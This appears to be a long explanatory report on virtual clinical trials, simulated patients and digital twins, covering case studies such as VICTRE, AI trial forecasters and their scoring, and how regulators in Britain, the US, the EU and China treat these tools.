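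The case for replacing controls with forecasts is strongest when a disease is severe, irreversible and rare, perhaps with too few patients to fill two groups, when no good treatment exists, and when a placebo would itself be a burden, as with sham surgery. The forecasts are most trustworthy if untreated patients follow a predictable course and the expected benefit is much larger than any plausible error in the model. If nearly all untreated children died before the age of two and most treated children were alive at five, an error of a few months in the forecasts would hardly matter.

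## Can a wholly virtual trial predict the result of a real one?

A wholly virtual trial can predict some real results, mainly where physics determines the outcome. Virtual trials have come close to the overall results of real studies of a breast-imaging method and a device for brain aneurysms, but those studies had already finished. For new drugs, companies have made some correct forecasts in advance, but too few to show that their simulations work.

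### The parts of a virtual trial

Suppose a company wants to compare two stents for people like Teresa without treating anyone. It needs a virtual population, such as 500 computer models of narrowed arteries that vary as real ones do. It also needs a model of the intervention, to calculate how each stent opens inside each artery, a model of the outcome, to calculate the blood pressure beyond the stent, and a rule for comparing the two groups, or "arms", of the trial. The better stent might be the one that brings the pressure ratio above 0.8 in more patients.

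Each virtual patient can receive both stents, so the company can compare how the same patient would do with each, which no real trial can do, though the comparison is only as accurate as the model.

### A virtual trial of breast imaging

Mammography takes a flat x-ray image of the breast. Tomosynthesis takes images from several angles and combines them into slices, so overlapping tissue is less likely to hide a tumour. *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) compared the two in a computer-simulated, or in silico, trial called VICTRE. The researchers, who worked at the FDA, modelled it on a real trial in which 31 radiologists read images of 326 women who had both kinds of scan.

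The researchers generated 2,986 virtual breasts with a program that placed fat, glands, ducts and blood vessels at random. Other software compressed the breasts, added small lesions to about two thirds of them, and traced x-rays through the tissue to a model of the detector. Thirty computer readers then judged whether each image contained a lesion. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* calls this last part a "clinician model", which an imaging trial needs because someone has to interpret the scans.

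The measure was again the AUC, which here is the chance that a reader finds an image with a lesion more suspicious than one without.

| | Virtual trial | Human trial |
|---|---|---|
| AUC with mammography | 0.901 | 0.818 |
| AUC with tomosynthesis | 0.960 | 0.861 |
| Gain from tomosynthesis | +0.059 | +0.043 |
| Gain for masses | +0.090 | +0.065 |
| Gain for calcifications (specks of calcium) | +0.027 | −0.047 |

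The overall gains agree, but the 95 percent interval for the human trial runs from about 0.01 to 0.08, so a wide range of simulated gains would have agreed with it.

For calcifications, the simulated trial showed a gain and the human trial a loss. The human result could be due to chance, since its interval runs from about −0.11 to +0.02, but the simulated gain lies outside even that wide range. Badano and colleagues call the two trials consistent because masses gained more than calcifications in both, but that agreement wouldn't tell a hospital which machine finds calcifications better.

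The researchers matched the virtual trial to the real machine, its radiation dose and the women's mix of breast densities. They also adjusted the simulated lesions beforehand until mammography performed about as well as published studies had reported, so the mammography score is weak evidence that the model is right. The gain from tomosynthesis is better evidence, because they did not look at tomosynthesis results while making these adjustments.

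The adjustment still left the calcifications too easy to find. The computer readers scored 0.971 on them with mammography, compared with 0.796 for the radiologists, so tomosynthesis could have added at most 0.029.

Some of what the model left out may explain the disagreement. The virtual patients never moved, and movement can blur small specks. This blurring may matter more for tomosynthesis, which took 25 exposures per scan. The computer readers were also given the location where a lesion would be if there was one, whereas a radiologist has to search the whole image. All the masses had the same shape, and the model omitted two kinds of lesion that made up 15 percent of the lesions in the human trial.

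VICTRE took 1.75 years, while the human trial took about four, and the researchers estimate that it used a third of the resources. They conclude that the FDA would have reached a similar decision about this machine from the simulation, but they present the method as a complement to human trials.

### A virtual trial of a brain device

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. A flow diverter is a fine mesh tube that doctors place across the opening of the bulge to slow the blood inside the bulge until a clot seals it. *In-silico trial of intracranial flow diverters replicates and expands insights* (Sarrami-Foroushani, Lassila and colleagues, 2021) describes a virtual trial of one such device, led from the University of Leeds.

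The researchers took 82 aneurysm shapes from patients' scans, placed a virtual device in each, and simulated blood flow at both normal and high blood pressure. They counted the treatment as a success if the average blood speed in the aneurysm fell by more than 35 percent. The trial had only one arm, and they compared its success rate with the rates in three real studies of the same device.

The device succeeded in 83 percent of the virtual patients with normal blood pressure and 67 percent of those with high blood pressure. About half the patients in the real studies had high blood pressure, and weighting the two virtual groups equally gives a success rate of 75 percent. The real studies reported success rates of 74 percent at six months, 75 percent at about eight months and 77 percent at a year.

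This apparently excellent match depends on which follow-up time is chosen, because the simulation doesn't include time. It calculates blood flow just after the doctor places the device, whereas real aneurysms can go on closing for years. In PUFS, the study with the six-month figure, the success rate rose to 87 percent at one year and 95 percent at five. Nothing in the model determines which of these figures it should match.

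The patients also differed. PUFS enrolled people with aneurysms larger than 10 millimetres, and nearly all of them received more than one device. The virtual aneurysms averaged 9 millimetres and received one device each. With the results for both blood pressures combined, the virtual success rate was 62 percent for aneurysms larger than 10 millimetres and 81 percent for smaller ones. In the real trials, the one-year rate was higher for the large aneurysms, at 87 percent in PUFS compared with 77 percent in PREMIER, a study of small and medium aneurysms. The extra devices in PUFS may explain this difference, and the virtual rate for large aneurysms comes from only 26 shapes. Still, the agreement on the overall rate may come partly from errors that cancel out.

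The 35 percent threshold came from an earlier study of 12 patients. Even if it had classified all 12 correctly, it could still misclassify about one patient in five. The researchers also tried a threshold of 20 percent, which gave a success rate of 78 percent, so the overall success rate doesn't depend much on the threshold.

The model left out long-term healing and how well the device sits against the artery wall. The main comparison also didn't cover safety, including how often the device causes strokes or bleeding, which a doctor would need to know when deciding whether to use it.

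The virtual trial's most useful result may be its finding that high blood pressure made the device less effective. None of the three real studies had reported this, and no real study could treat the same aneurysm twice. The finding is a hypothesis that researchers could test by following real patients, as the Leeds team planned to do.

### Five correct forecasts out of six

In September 2026, Novartis's drug del-desiran failed a late-stage trial in a rare form of muscular dystrophy. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, had predicted in July that the benefit would be insignificant. The company says it uses DNA sequencing to simulate people who meet a trial's entry criteria, then gives them a model of the drug. It shared several forecasts with Reuters before the results came out, and five of the first six were right, according to the Reuters report *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*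 (Beasley, 2026).

Somebody flipping a coin would get at least five out of six right 11 percent of the time:

(6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 0.11

Always predicting the more common outcome could do better. If 70 percent of such trials fail, a forecaster who always predicts failure has a 42 percent chance of getting at least five of six right. In this set, two vaccines succeeded, three drugs failed, and one had a weak benefit. If the weak benefit counts as a failure, always predicting failure would have been right four times, one fewer than BioinvestGPT.

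In December 2026, Biogen announced that its drug litifilimab had missed its main goals in two trials in systemic lupus, as BioinvestGPT had predicted. BioinvestGPT has now been right about six drugs out of seven, while always predicting failure would have been right about five. The two trials tested the same drug in the same disease, so they are closer to one forecast than two. Before the result, a Biogen executive had told Reuters that AI trained on past lupus trials might lean towards predicting failure, because so few lupus drugs have succeeded. A model with that bias would have predicted this result correctly. Biogen also reported that patients on placebo did better than in an earlier trial, so the forecast may have been right for the wrong reason.

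A strength of BioinvestGPT's forecasts is that they were made in advance, and the one about del-desiran was not obvious. Novartis's shares fell 11 percent on the news, so investors had expected a better result. QuantHealth, based in Tel Aviv, uses patient records to simulate how individuals would respond to a treatment. According to BiopharmaTrend, the company says it has simulated more than 350 trials with up to about 90 percent accuracy. That figure is the best accuracy rather than the average, and simulating a trial that has already reported is not forecasting.

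### How to score the forecasts

Testing a model on past trials can make it look much better than it is. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four language models which of 675 late-stage cancer trials had been completed. Anyone who tests a patient simulator on old trials could run into the same problems, although these models were not simulating patients.

One problem was that the input revealed the answer. When a trial ends, the public registry replaces the planned number of participants with the actual number. The median completed trial had enrolled 102 percent of its target and the median stopped trial 47 percent, so a model could identify many of the stopped trials without using any medical information.

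The models also identified 43 to 69 percent of the trials by their exact registry number when given only design details, without the title or the number of participants. GPT-5.5 had an AUC of 0.84 on the old trials even without the enrolment figures, but 0.65 on 136 other trials whose final status appeared only after its training data ended.

A model can also rank trials fairly well and still give poor probabilities. The Brier score measures this:

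Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 90 percent for something that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.81, while a forecast of 60 percent has one of 0.36. About 75 percent of the 675 trials finished, and giving every trial that probability would score 0.185. One of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, forecast 0 or 100 percent for most trials and scored worse, at 0.223.

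A proper test of a trial simulator would start with a public register, where the company records each forecast before the trial's result is known and can't change it later. Formation Bio, an American drug developer, already keeps its own time-stamped forecasts, but *Introducing Delphi*, its article, names one correct forecast and gives no overall score. The register has to include every forecast, because otherwise a company could make fifty and publicise only the best six.

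The company should also predict the size of the effect, with an interval. Suppose it predicts that a drug will cut heart attacks by 20 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 30 percent. If the real reduction is 3 percent, the forecast was wrong, even if the trial was large enough to make that reduction statistically significant.

The simulator's scores then need to be better than those of other forecasting methods, such as using the usual success rate for similar trials and asking specialists who have read the same protocols. If always predicting failure is right 70 percent of the time and a simulator is right 80 percent, it would take about 150 trials to show the difference reliably.

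Fezzi's 136 later trials come close to such a test, because GPT-5.5 could not have learned their outcomes in training. But the models made their forecasts after the trials had ended, and no experts forecast the same trials. The models also predicted whether a trial would finish, not whether the drug worked. Only 16 percent of the stopped trials in the main dataset had stopped for lack of benefit.

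Economists tried something similar in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), using questions that researchers had registered in advance and papers released after the models' training data ended. They also searched talks, CVs and news reports for leaked results, and asked the models to say when they recalled a result. Medical researchers could copy these checks.

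### Why drugs are harder to simulate

BioinvestGPT made one wrong forecast, that the drug pelacarsen would succeed in its trial. Pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood, but in the trial it did not reduce the risk of a major heart attack or stroke. The company's co-founder told Reuters that "we got the mechanism wrong", because the model did not account for inherited differences in the particle's size.

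To predict a trial like this, a model has to be right about how the drug affects the particle, how the particle affects the artery, and how changes in the artery lead to a heart attack. Often nobody knows whether one of those steps holds until the trial is over, and more computing power can't settle it sooner.

VICTRE had no such gap, because physicists know how x-rays pass through tissue and the outcome was a judgement about an image. If the question had been whether tomosynthesis saves lives, the model would also have needed to predict how tumours grow and respond to treatment. The flow diverter trial falls in between, because the equations of blood flow are well established but clotting and healing are less well understood. The researchers therefore used a fall in blood speed as a substitute for a sealed aneurysm.

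Some drugs, such as insulin, are well enough understood to simulate. A simulation is more credible for a new dose of a familiar drug than for the first drug to act on a new target.

Even an imperfect forecast could help a company decide which drugs to test first. QuantHealth's chief medical officer goes further and expects that it will soon be unethical to put patients through a trial that will probably fail. But if a company cancels a trial because of a forecast, it can't learn whether the forecast was right. Suppose 40 of 100 drugs work, and a simulator correctly classifies 80 percent of those that work and 80 percent of those that don't. If companies test only the drugs predicted to work, 32 of the 44 trials will succeed, which would look impressive. But another eight drugs that work will never reach a trial, and nobody will find out unless companies test some of the drugs predicted to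 fail.

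## How are these tools regulated?

The rules depend mainly on what a tool is for, so the same software can be regulated as a medical device in a hospital and unregulated in a medical school. Regulators have written a good deal about models that guide treatment or support an application for a new product, but much less about patients simulated by language models, even though a company may rely on these simulated patients to argue that its health chatbot is safe.

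The table shows how this works for Teresa's artery model and for the language model that plays her.

| Use | Usual legal status |
|---|---|
| A cardiologist uses the artery model to decide whether Teresa needs a stent | Medical device |
| A manufacturer uses it to show how a new stent would perform | Evidence in the application for the stent |
| A lecturer uses it to explain narrowed arteries | Usually outside device law |
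| A student practises taking a history from the language model | Usually outside device law |
| Software marks the student's interview for an examination | Usually outside device law, but probably "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act |
| A company tests a chatbot on the language model | Test method, which a device regulator sees only if the chatbot is a device |

### Twins that guide treatment

Software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates these devices. Through its AI Airlock programme, companies and officials test the current rules on real products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) confirms that AI with a medical purpose falls under device law.

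The EU classifies medical devices by risk. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, and it is class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A digital twin used to decide where to burn heart tissue would probably be in one of the higher classes.

Doctors can use an unauthorised device in a study if the regulator agrees. The TWIN-VT study of heart ablation ran under one such permission, an investigational device exemption from the FDA. The exemption doesn't allow anyone to sell the twins, and the FDA can grant one without finding that the device works.

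American law also exempts some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must let the clinician independently review the basis for its advice, and it must not analyse medical images. A heart twin built from an MRI scan therefore can't qualify, but a program that suggests a drug from a patient's written history might, if it shows the reasons for its suggestion.

This exemption assumes that clinicians will check the advice. TORTUS, one of the products in the Airlock, listens to consultations and drafts the notes. Its precision in real use was 0.989, or roughly one error in 90. Participants in the MHRA's workshops thought that users of such a reliable product might gradually stop looking for errors. Nobody in the workshops measured this, but doctors might plausibly also read a twin's recommendations less carefully after agreeing with many of them.

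Twins raise a further problem because they change. Device law mostly assumes that a regulator assesses a fixed product and that the maker returns to the regulator before making a significant change. One solution is a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes and the regulator agrees to them all at once. The FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. They are not yet formally part of British rules, and the MHRA's report recommends developing guidance on them.

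Such a plan would suit a company that retrains its model every year on new patients. A twin that adjusts to a single patient's latest scan may not need one. If the procedure for adjusting is fixed, the twin is arguably working as designed, and the regulator should have assessed that procedure at the start. But a series of small adjustments could still produce a version of the twin that nobody tested. The MHRA acknowledges a similar weakness in its rules on monitoring devices after sale, which rely on changes in performance being discrete and detectable, whereas some AI systems change continuously.

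### Models as evidence

When a model supports an application for another product, the regulator judges the model as evidence. The United States has three main documents on this.

| FDA document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Device-modelling guidance, November 2023 | Final | Physics-based and other mechanistic models in device applications |
| AI guidance, January 2025 | Issued as a draft | AI that supports decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs |
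| M15, June 2026 | Final | Models used in developing drugs |

None of the three is binding. Under the FDA's notice announcing M15, a company can use another approach that satisfies the law. Regulators in the International Council for Harmonisation endorsed M15 in February 2026, so a company can expect broadly similar questions in the United States, Europe and Japan. The AI draft has less weight because it will represent the FDA's thinking only "when finalized".

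The FDA's AI draft does not cover drug discovery, or uses such as allocating resources that don't affect patients' safety or the reliability of a study. It therefore probably doesn't apply to a company that uses simulated trials to decide which of its drugs to fund. If the company used the same simulation in place of a control group, the draft would apply, because the FDA would then be relying on the output.

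Neither document directly covers a statistical model used in a device trial. For example, the maker of a new heart valve might want to use forecasts learned from health records as its control group. The 2023 guidance is for devices but applies only to models based on first principles, while the AI draft is written for drugs. The FDA could still apply its general rules on clinical evidence, and according to the draft, its recommendations may be relevant to other medical products. But the company would have to work out which parts apply.

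In January 2026, the American and European agencies (the FDA and EMA) also published ten general principles for AI in drug development, covering it from design to long-term maintenance (Zhang, Li and Fu, 2026). Zhang, Li and Fu's commentary calls this the first such agreement between the two. Principles this general are useful for deciding what to document, but not for settling whether a particular forecast is accurate enough.

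### Europe's qualification route

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) can assess a method before any company uses it in an application. If EMA is satisfied, it publishes a qualification opinion stating what the method can be used for, and any company can then cite the opinion. PROCOVA, the method of adjusting a trial's results with forecasts, took this route. MedDeviceGuide's *Digital Twins and Synthetic Data in Medical Device Validation* notes that EMA qualified its first AI-based diagnostic tool in 2025.

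An agency opinion that several companies can rely on is attractive for virtual patients because validating them is expensive, and it makes little sense for ten companies using the same virtual population to each validate it separately. The risk is that companies treat the opinion as general approval and use the method for purposes the agency never considered.

In Silico World, an EU-funded project on removing barriers to simulated trials, recommends that EMA consider separating the panels that advise on new methods from those that authorise drugs. There is a reasonable case for this, since judging a simulation takes knowledge of numerical methods that a specialist in drug trials may not have. But the people who authorise drugs have to rely on the method, and they might not trust it if they had no part in qualifying it.

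EMA does not authorise medical devices. Private organisations called notified bodies assess the riskier ones, and the EU has no comparable way to qualify a method for use across all notified bodies. MedDeviceGuide, which is written for device companies, reports that a December 2025 proposal to simplify EU device law explicitly acknowledged simulated evidence. That would be welcome to makers of stents and heart valves, but they would still need to know how much simulated evidence is enough.

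### Teaching and examinations

Training simulators usually fall outside medical device law because nobody uses them to diagnose or treat real patients. The FDA's policy on software lists educational tools for medical training among the products that are not devices. A simulated patient with badly wrong symptoms can therefore be sold without any health regulator reviewing it.

Different rules can apply if a school uses the simulator to assess students. The EU's AI Act classes AI that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk, so its maker must manage risks, control the quality of its data and allow for human oversight. This would probably cover a program that plays Teresa and then marks the student, or a separate grader that marks the transcript, but probably not a program that only plays Teresa.

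The Act also bans most systems that infer students' emotions from their faces or voices. A simulator that scores a student's tone of voice for empathy could fall under this ban, but one that scores only the written words would not.

As passed in 2024, the Act applied its high-risk requirements to educational AI from August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. The legal duties of a medical school that buys a grading system for five years could therefore change during that period.

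The Act protects students more than it protects future patients. It applies to a grader that might unfairly fail a student, but it does not address whether practising on agreeable simulated patients makes doctors worse at persuading real people. It leaves that question to medical schools and their accreditors.

### Simulated patients as a test method

When a company tests a chatbot on simulated patients, a device regulator would consider the simulated patients only as part of the evidence for the chatbot. The simulated patients aren't a medical product themselves. They don't treat anyone, and the company may never sell them.

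None of the FDA's three documents explains when such a test would be enough. The 2023 guidance excludes language models, and the other two concern drugs. The agency does have a programme for qualifying tools used in device development, and it could in principle cover a set of simulated patients. Applicants would have to define the set's purpose, such as checking whether a chatbot recognises emergencies in English-speaking adults.

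The nearest thing to a standard comes from researchers. Imperial College London's *Evidence generation for digital health technologies* proposes a framework called SIROS for judging clinical simulation, in which people use a product in an imitation of a medical setting, as regulatory evidence. The framework came out of a Delphi study, in which experts answer successive rounds of questions until they reach a measure of agreement. It covers software that clinicians use in providing care, but not tools for patients, such as a health chatbot for the public.

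The PHG Foundation's *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* introduces a report, written with the MHRA, on using artificial data in applications for AI devices. It singles out cases where such data make up a substantial part of the evidence. Transcripts of conversations with simulated patients are also artificial data, but they pose a partly different problem because errors can build up over a conversation. A simulated patient responds to what the chatbot says, whereas an artificial X-ray stays the same whatever the device does.

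A case from the Airlock shows that results from a virtual environment may not hold in practice. TORTUS's developers tested two safeguards, first in a virtual environment and then in real use. The one that removed content the program had made up worked in both. The other was meant to stop people from manipulating the program with hostile prompts. It did much to keep the program within its intended role in the virtual tests, but made no significant difference in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the program.

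The second safeguard may still be worth having, since somebody could attack the program later. But a developer who looked only at the virtual tests would have greatly overestimated how much the safeguard helped ordinary users. The experts who advise the MHRA on the Airlock warned that companies may prepare for rare conditions and miss the variation that actually occurs. Similarly, a developer using simulated patients might make a chatbot very good at handling an aggressive patient and never discover that it fails with polite patients who leave things out.

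Regulators need not reject simulated tests. The first safeguard shows that virtual results can apply to real patients. The MHRA concludes that companies should design their tests around realistic use and plan from the start to monitor the product once it is in use.

### Chatbots that no device regulator sees

A company can also avoid MHRA regulation by saying that its chatbot is not for medical use, because products that aren't medical devices are outside the agency's remit. A "wellness" chatbot could therefore go on sale after tests on simulated patients alone, or without any tests.

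The boundary of what counts as a medical device is hard to enforce in practice. Numan, which offers help with weight loss, brought an AI system to the Airlock to find out when it would become a medical device. Several of its features looked harmless individually, but workshop participants thought of the system as a device because it combined clinician-reviewed test results, a memory of earlier conversations and advice tailored to a person's condition. They paid more attention to what the system did than to how it was labelled.

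A generative program can also cross the boundary without anyone adding a feature. In TORTUS's real-world test, about 39 percent of notes contained something outside the product's intended role with the safeguards off, and 20 percent with them on. The MHRA found that disclaimers do not prevent this. Advisers to the Airlock pointed out that nobody checks a company's statement of intended purpose before a device in the lowest risk class goes on sale.

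The same thing could happen to a training simulator. Suppose a hospital buys a language-model patient so that junior doctors can practise difficult conversations. One doctor pastes in the history of a woman she is due to see that afternoon and asks the simulated patient how it would react to stopping treatment. She is using the program to help decide what to do for a real patient. The maker never intended this use, so the program probably isn't a medical device, and no regulator has checked whether its answer resembles the one the woman would give.

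### Plans in Britain

British researchers and companies have pressed for clearer rules on simulation, mostly so they can use it more. Alejandro Frangi (2025), a professor at the University of Manchester, argues that computer-based testing could lower the cost of developing medicines and devices, and that Britain's slow approvals and shortage of trials make this urgent. He wants the government to support regulatory science, the research into how regulators should judge new methods.

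Other industries already use simulation to show that products are safe. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Cross Regulator Workshop on CMS Report* (2024) describes a meeting where medical regulators could learn from them. The comparison is more helpful for simulating a stent or a heart valve, because the physics of metal under stress is much the same in any industry, than for simulating whether a patient will believe a chatbot.

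The most recent British proposal is a framework for using computer-simulated patients to support regulators' decisions about medical devices. A consortium led by the University of Manchester published it in October 2026, according to The Biotech Times' *Manchester-led team maps path for virtual patients in device regulation* (2026). The consortium can't bind the MHRA, so the framework will matter only if regulators adopt it or companies find that following it gets their evidence accepted.

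In September 2025, the MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new set of rules. The commission's recommendations are meant to shape the third phase of the Airlock, which has three years of funding from April 2026.

### What China has actually encouraged

Some Chinese reports suggest that China has gone further. Huxiu's *"AI doctors" won't sell, but "AI patients" are already priced at 2.6 million yuan* (2026) says that in June 2026, five days after the FDA issued M15, the Chinese drug regulator and three other departments expressly encouraged virtual patients in clinical trials. If true, this would be the clearest official support anywhere.

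The date and the number of departments match China's revised rules for drug trials, which China Daily's *China bolsters integrity of clinical trials* (2026) describes as a joint document from the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) and three other departments. But the NMPA's *Good Clinical Practice for Drug Clinical Trials* (2026) does not mention virtual patients or digital twins. Article 13 requires only that new trial technologies and methods meet ethical, scientific and legal requirements. The NMPA's *Question and Answer Document on Good Clinical Practice for Drug Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that this article sets boundaries to support new technology, and doesn't mention virtual patients either.

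Official comments have been more enthusiastic than the text of the rules. When the rules took effect in September, Cui Hao of the NMPA's inspection centre said they encourage and support the proper use of AI and other new methods, according to CCTV.com's *New GCP leads changes in clinical trials* (2026). A company could reasonably take this as permission to experiment, but it would be unwise to assume that the NMPA will accept a virtual control group.

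Beijing Youth Daily's *"Computational medicine" opens a new path to precision care* (2026) reports that ten Chinese government departments issued a five-year plan for the drug industry in September 2026 that promotes "computational medicine" alongside AI and supercomputing. *A new drug for $100 million?* (Wu Simin, 2026) describes computational medicine as building models of disease on which researchers can run virtual trials. The plan is likely to bring money and attention to the field, but it doesn't set a standard for approving drugs.

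Hospitals are already responding. Qilu Hospital of Shandong University has announced plans to spend up to 2.625 million yuan on a system for virtual trials, according to Huxiu. Wu reports that public hospitals in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou are preparing or exploring such trials.

The evidence behind this interest is still thin. Wu describes a project at Peking University Cancer Hospital in which patients in a real breast cancer trial also had digital twins in a virtual one. By 2024, the predicted response had matched the real one in all of the first six patients. But if four in five patients in such a trial don't respond, predicting no response for everyone would be right for all six about 26 percent of the time.

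Li Haiyan, who directs drug trials at Peking University Third Hospital, is more cautious. She told Wu Qilong (2026), in *China ranks first in the number of drug trials*, that virtual trials are at an early stage worldwide and that nobody can yet say accurately how much time or money they save. She listed three obstacles: the need for acceptance by regulators, for reliable data and for computing power.

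### When the simulated patient changes

Rules written for fixed products also fit language-model patients poorly, because developers usually build these patients on another company's general-purpose model, which that company may update or withdraw. If a chatbot passes a test with simulated patients in March and fails it in September, the chatbot may have got worse, or a model update may have made the simulated patients more demanding. The MHRA's report describes the same problem for medical products built on other companies' models, whose behaviour can change in ways that are hard to trace to a particular event.

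Simulated patients could be especially useful for checking updates. Suppose a chatbot underrates 5 percent of emergencies and a new version underrates 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in real use, the company would need about 430 emergencies with each version. If one user in fifty has an emergency, that means roughly 21,500 users for each version, and the company would have to find out what was really wrong with them. With simulated patients, it could run the same cases on both versions in an afternoon, before releasing the update.

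That comparison is fair only if the simulated patients stay the same. A regulator could ask the company to record the exact version of the model and keep its instructions and case files. This would take little effort, but it wouldn't help if the supplier had switched off the old version.

### How strict should the rules be?

The case for stricter rules is strongest for chatbots that give medical advice to the public. The company chooses the simulated patients, runs the test and decides what counts as a pass, while its users bear the consequences of a mistake. In the Oxford experiment, simulated patients did much better than people with the same chatbots, so such a test can overstate how well a chatbot works for real users. Voluntary standards also put careful companies at a disadvantage, because a company that pays for a study with real users may reach the market a year after a rival that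 doesn't.

ABHI (2026), which represents the health technology industry in Britain, told the MHRA that existing device legislation was sufficient for AI for now and asked for requirements proportionate to risk. Its members would pay much of the cost of new rules, but its argument has some merit. Slow approval also harms patients if it delays a good product, and regulators can already refuse a device whose evidence is poor.

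That reply works only for products that regulators review. It doesn't cover a chatbot sold for "wellness", and a company with a genuine medical device still has to guess how much weight regulators will give its simulated tests.

A better argument against setting detailed standards now is that regulators might choose the wrong ones. A few years ago, the obvious standard would have been that simulated patients must be hard to tell from real ones. Companies would have spent money adding hesitations and spelling mistakes, and a simulator could have met the standard while still misestimating how many people would call an ambulance.

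The case against regulating simulators for ordinary teaching seems convincing. Students already practise on classmates who play patients badly, and nobody proposes regulating that. Teachers can notice a poor simulator and stop using it, while the cost of formal approval would fall hardest on small schools and free software. Simulators used in examinations deserve more scrutiny, because candidates can't choose another examiner and exam bodies already have to defend their results on appeal.

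A modest first step for chatbots would be to require companies to publish which tests used simulated patients, how they built them, and whether anyone had compared the results with those of real users. Regulators could require this before agreeing on a pass mark. Hospitals and insurers could extend the rule to products outside device law by making disclosure a condition of purchase. The MHRA's report points in this direction by recommending that everyone involved consider how to give users and buyers of such products more visibility and clarify who is accountable. Some companies would presumably admit that they had made no comparison with real users, and a hospital could then ask for one before signing the contract.
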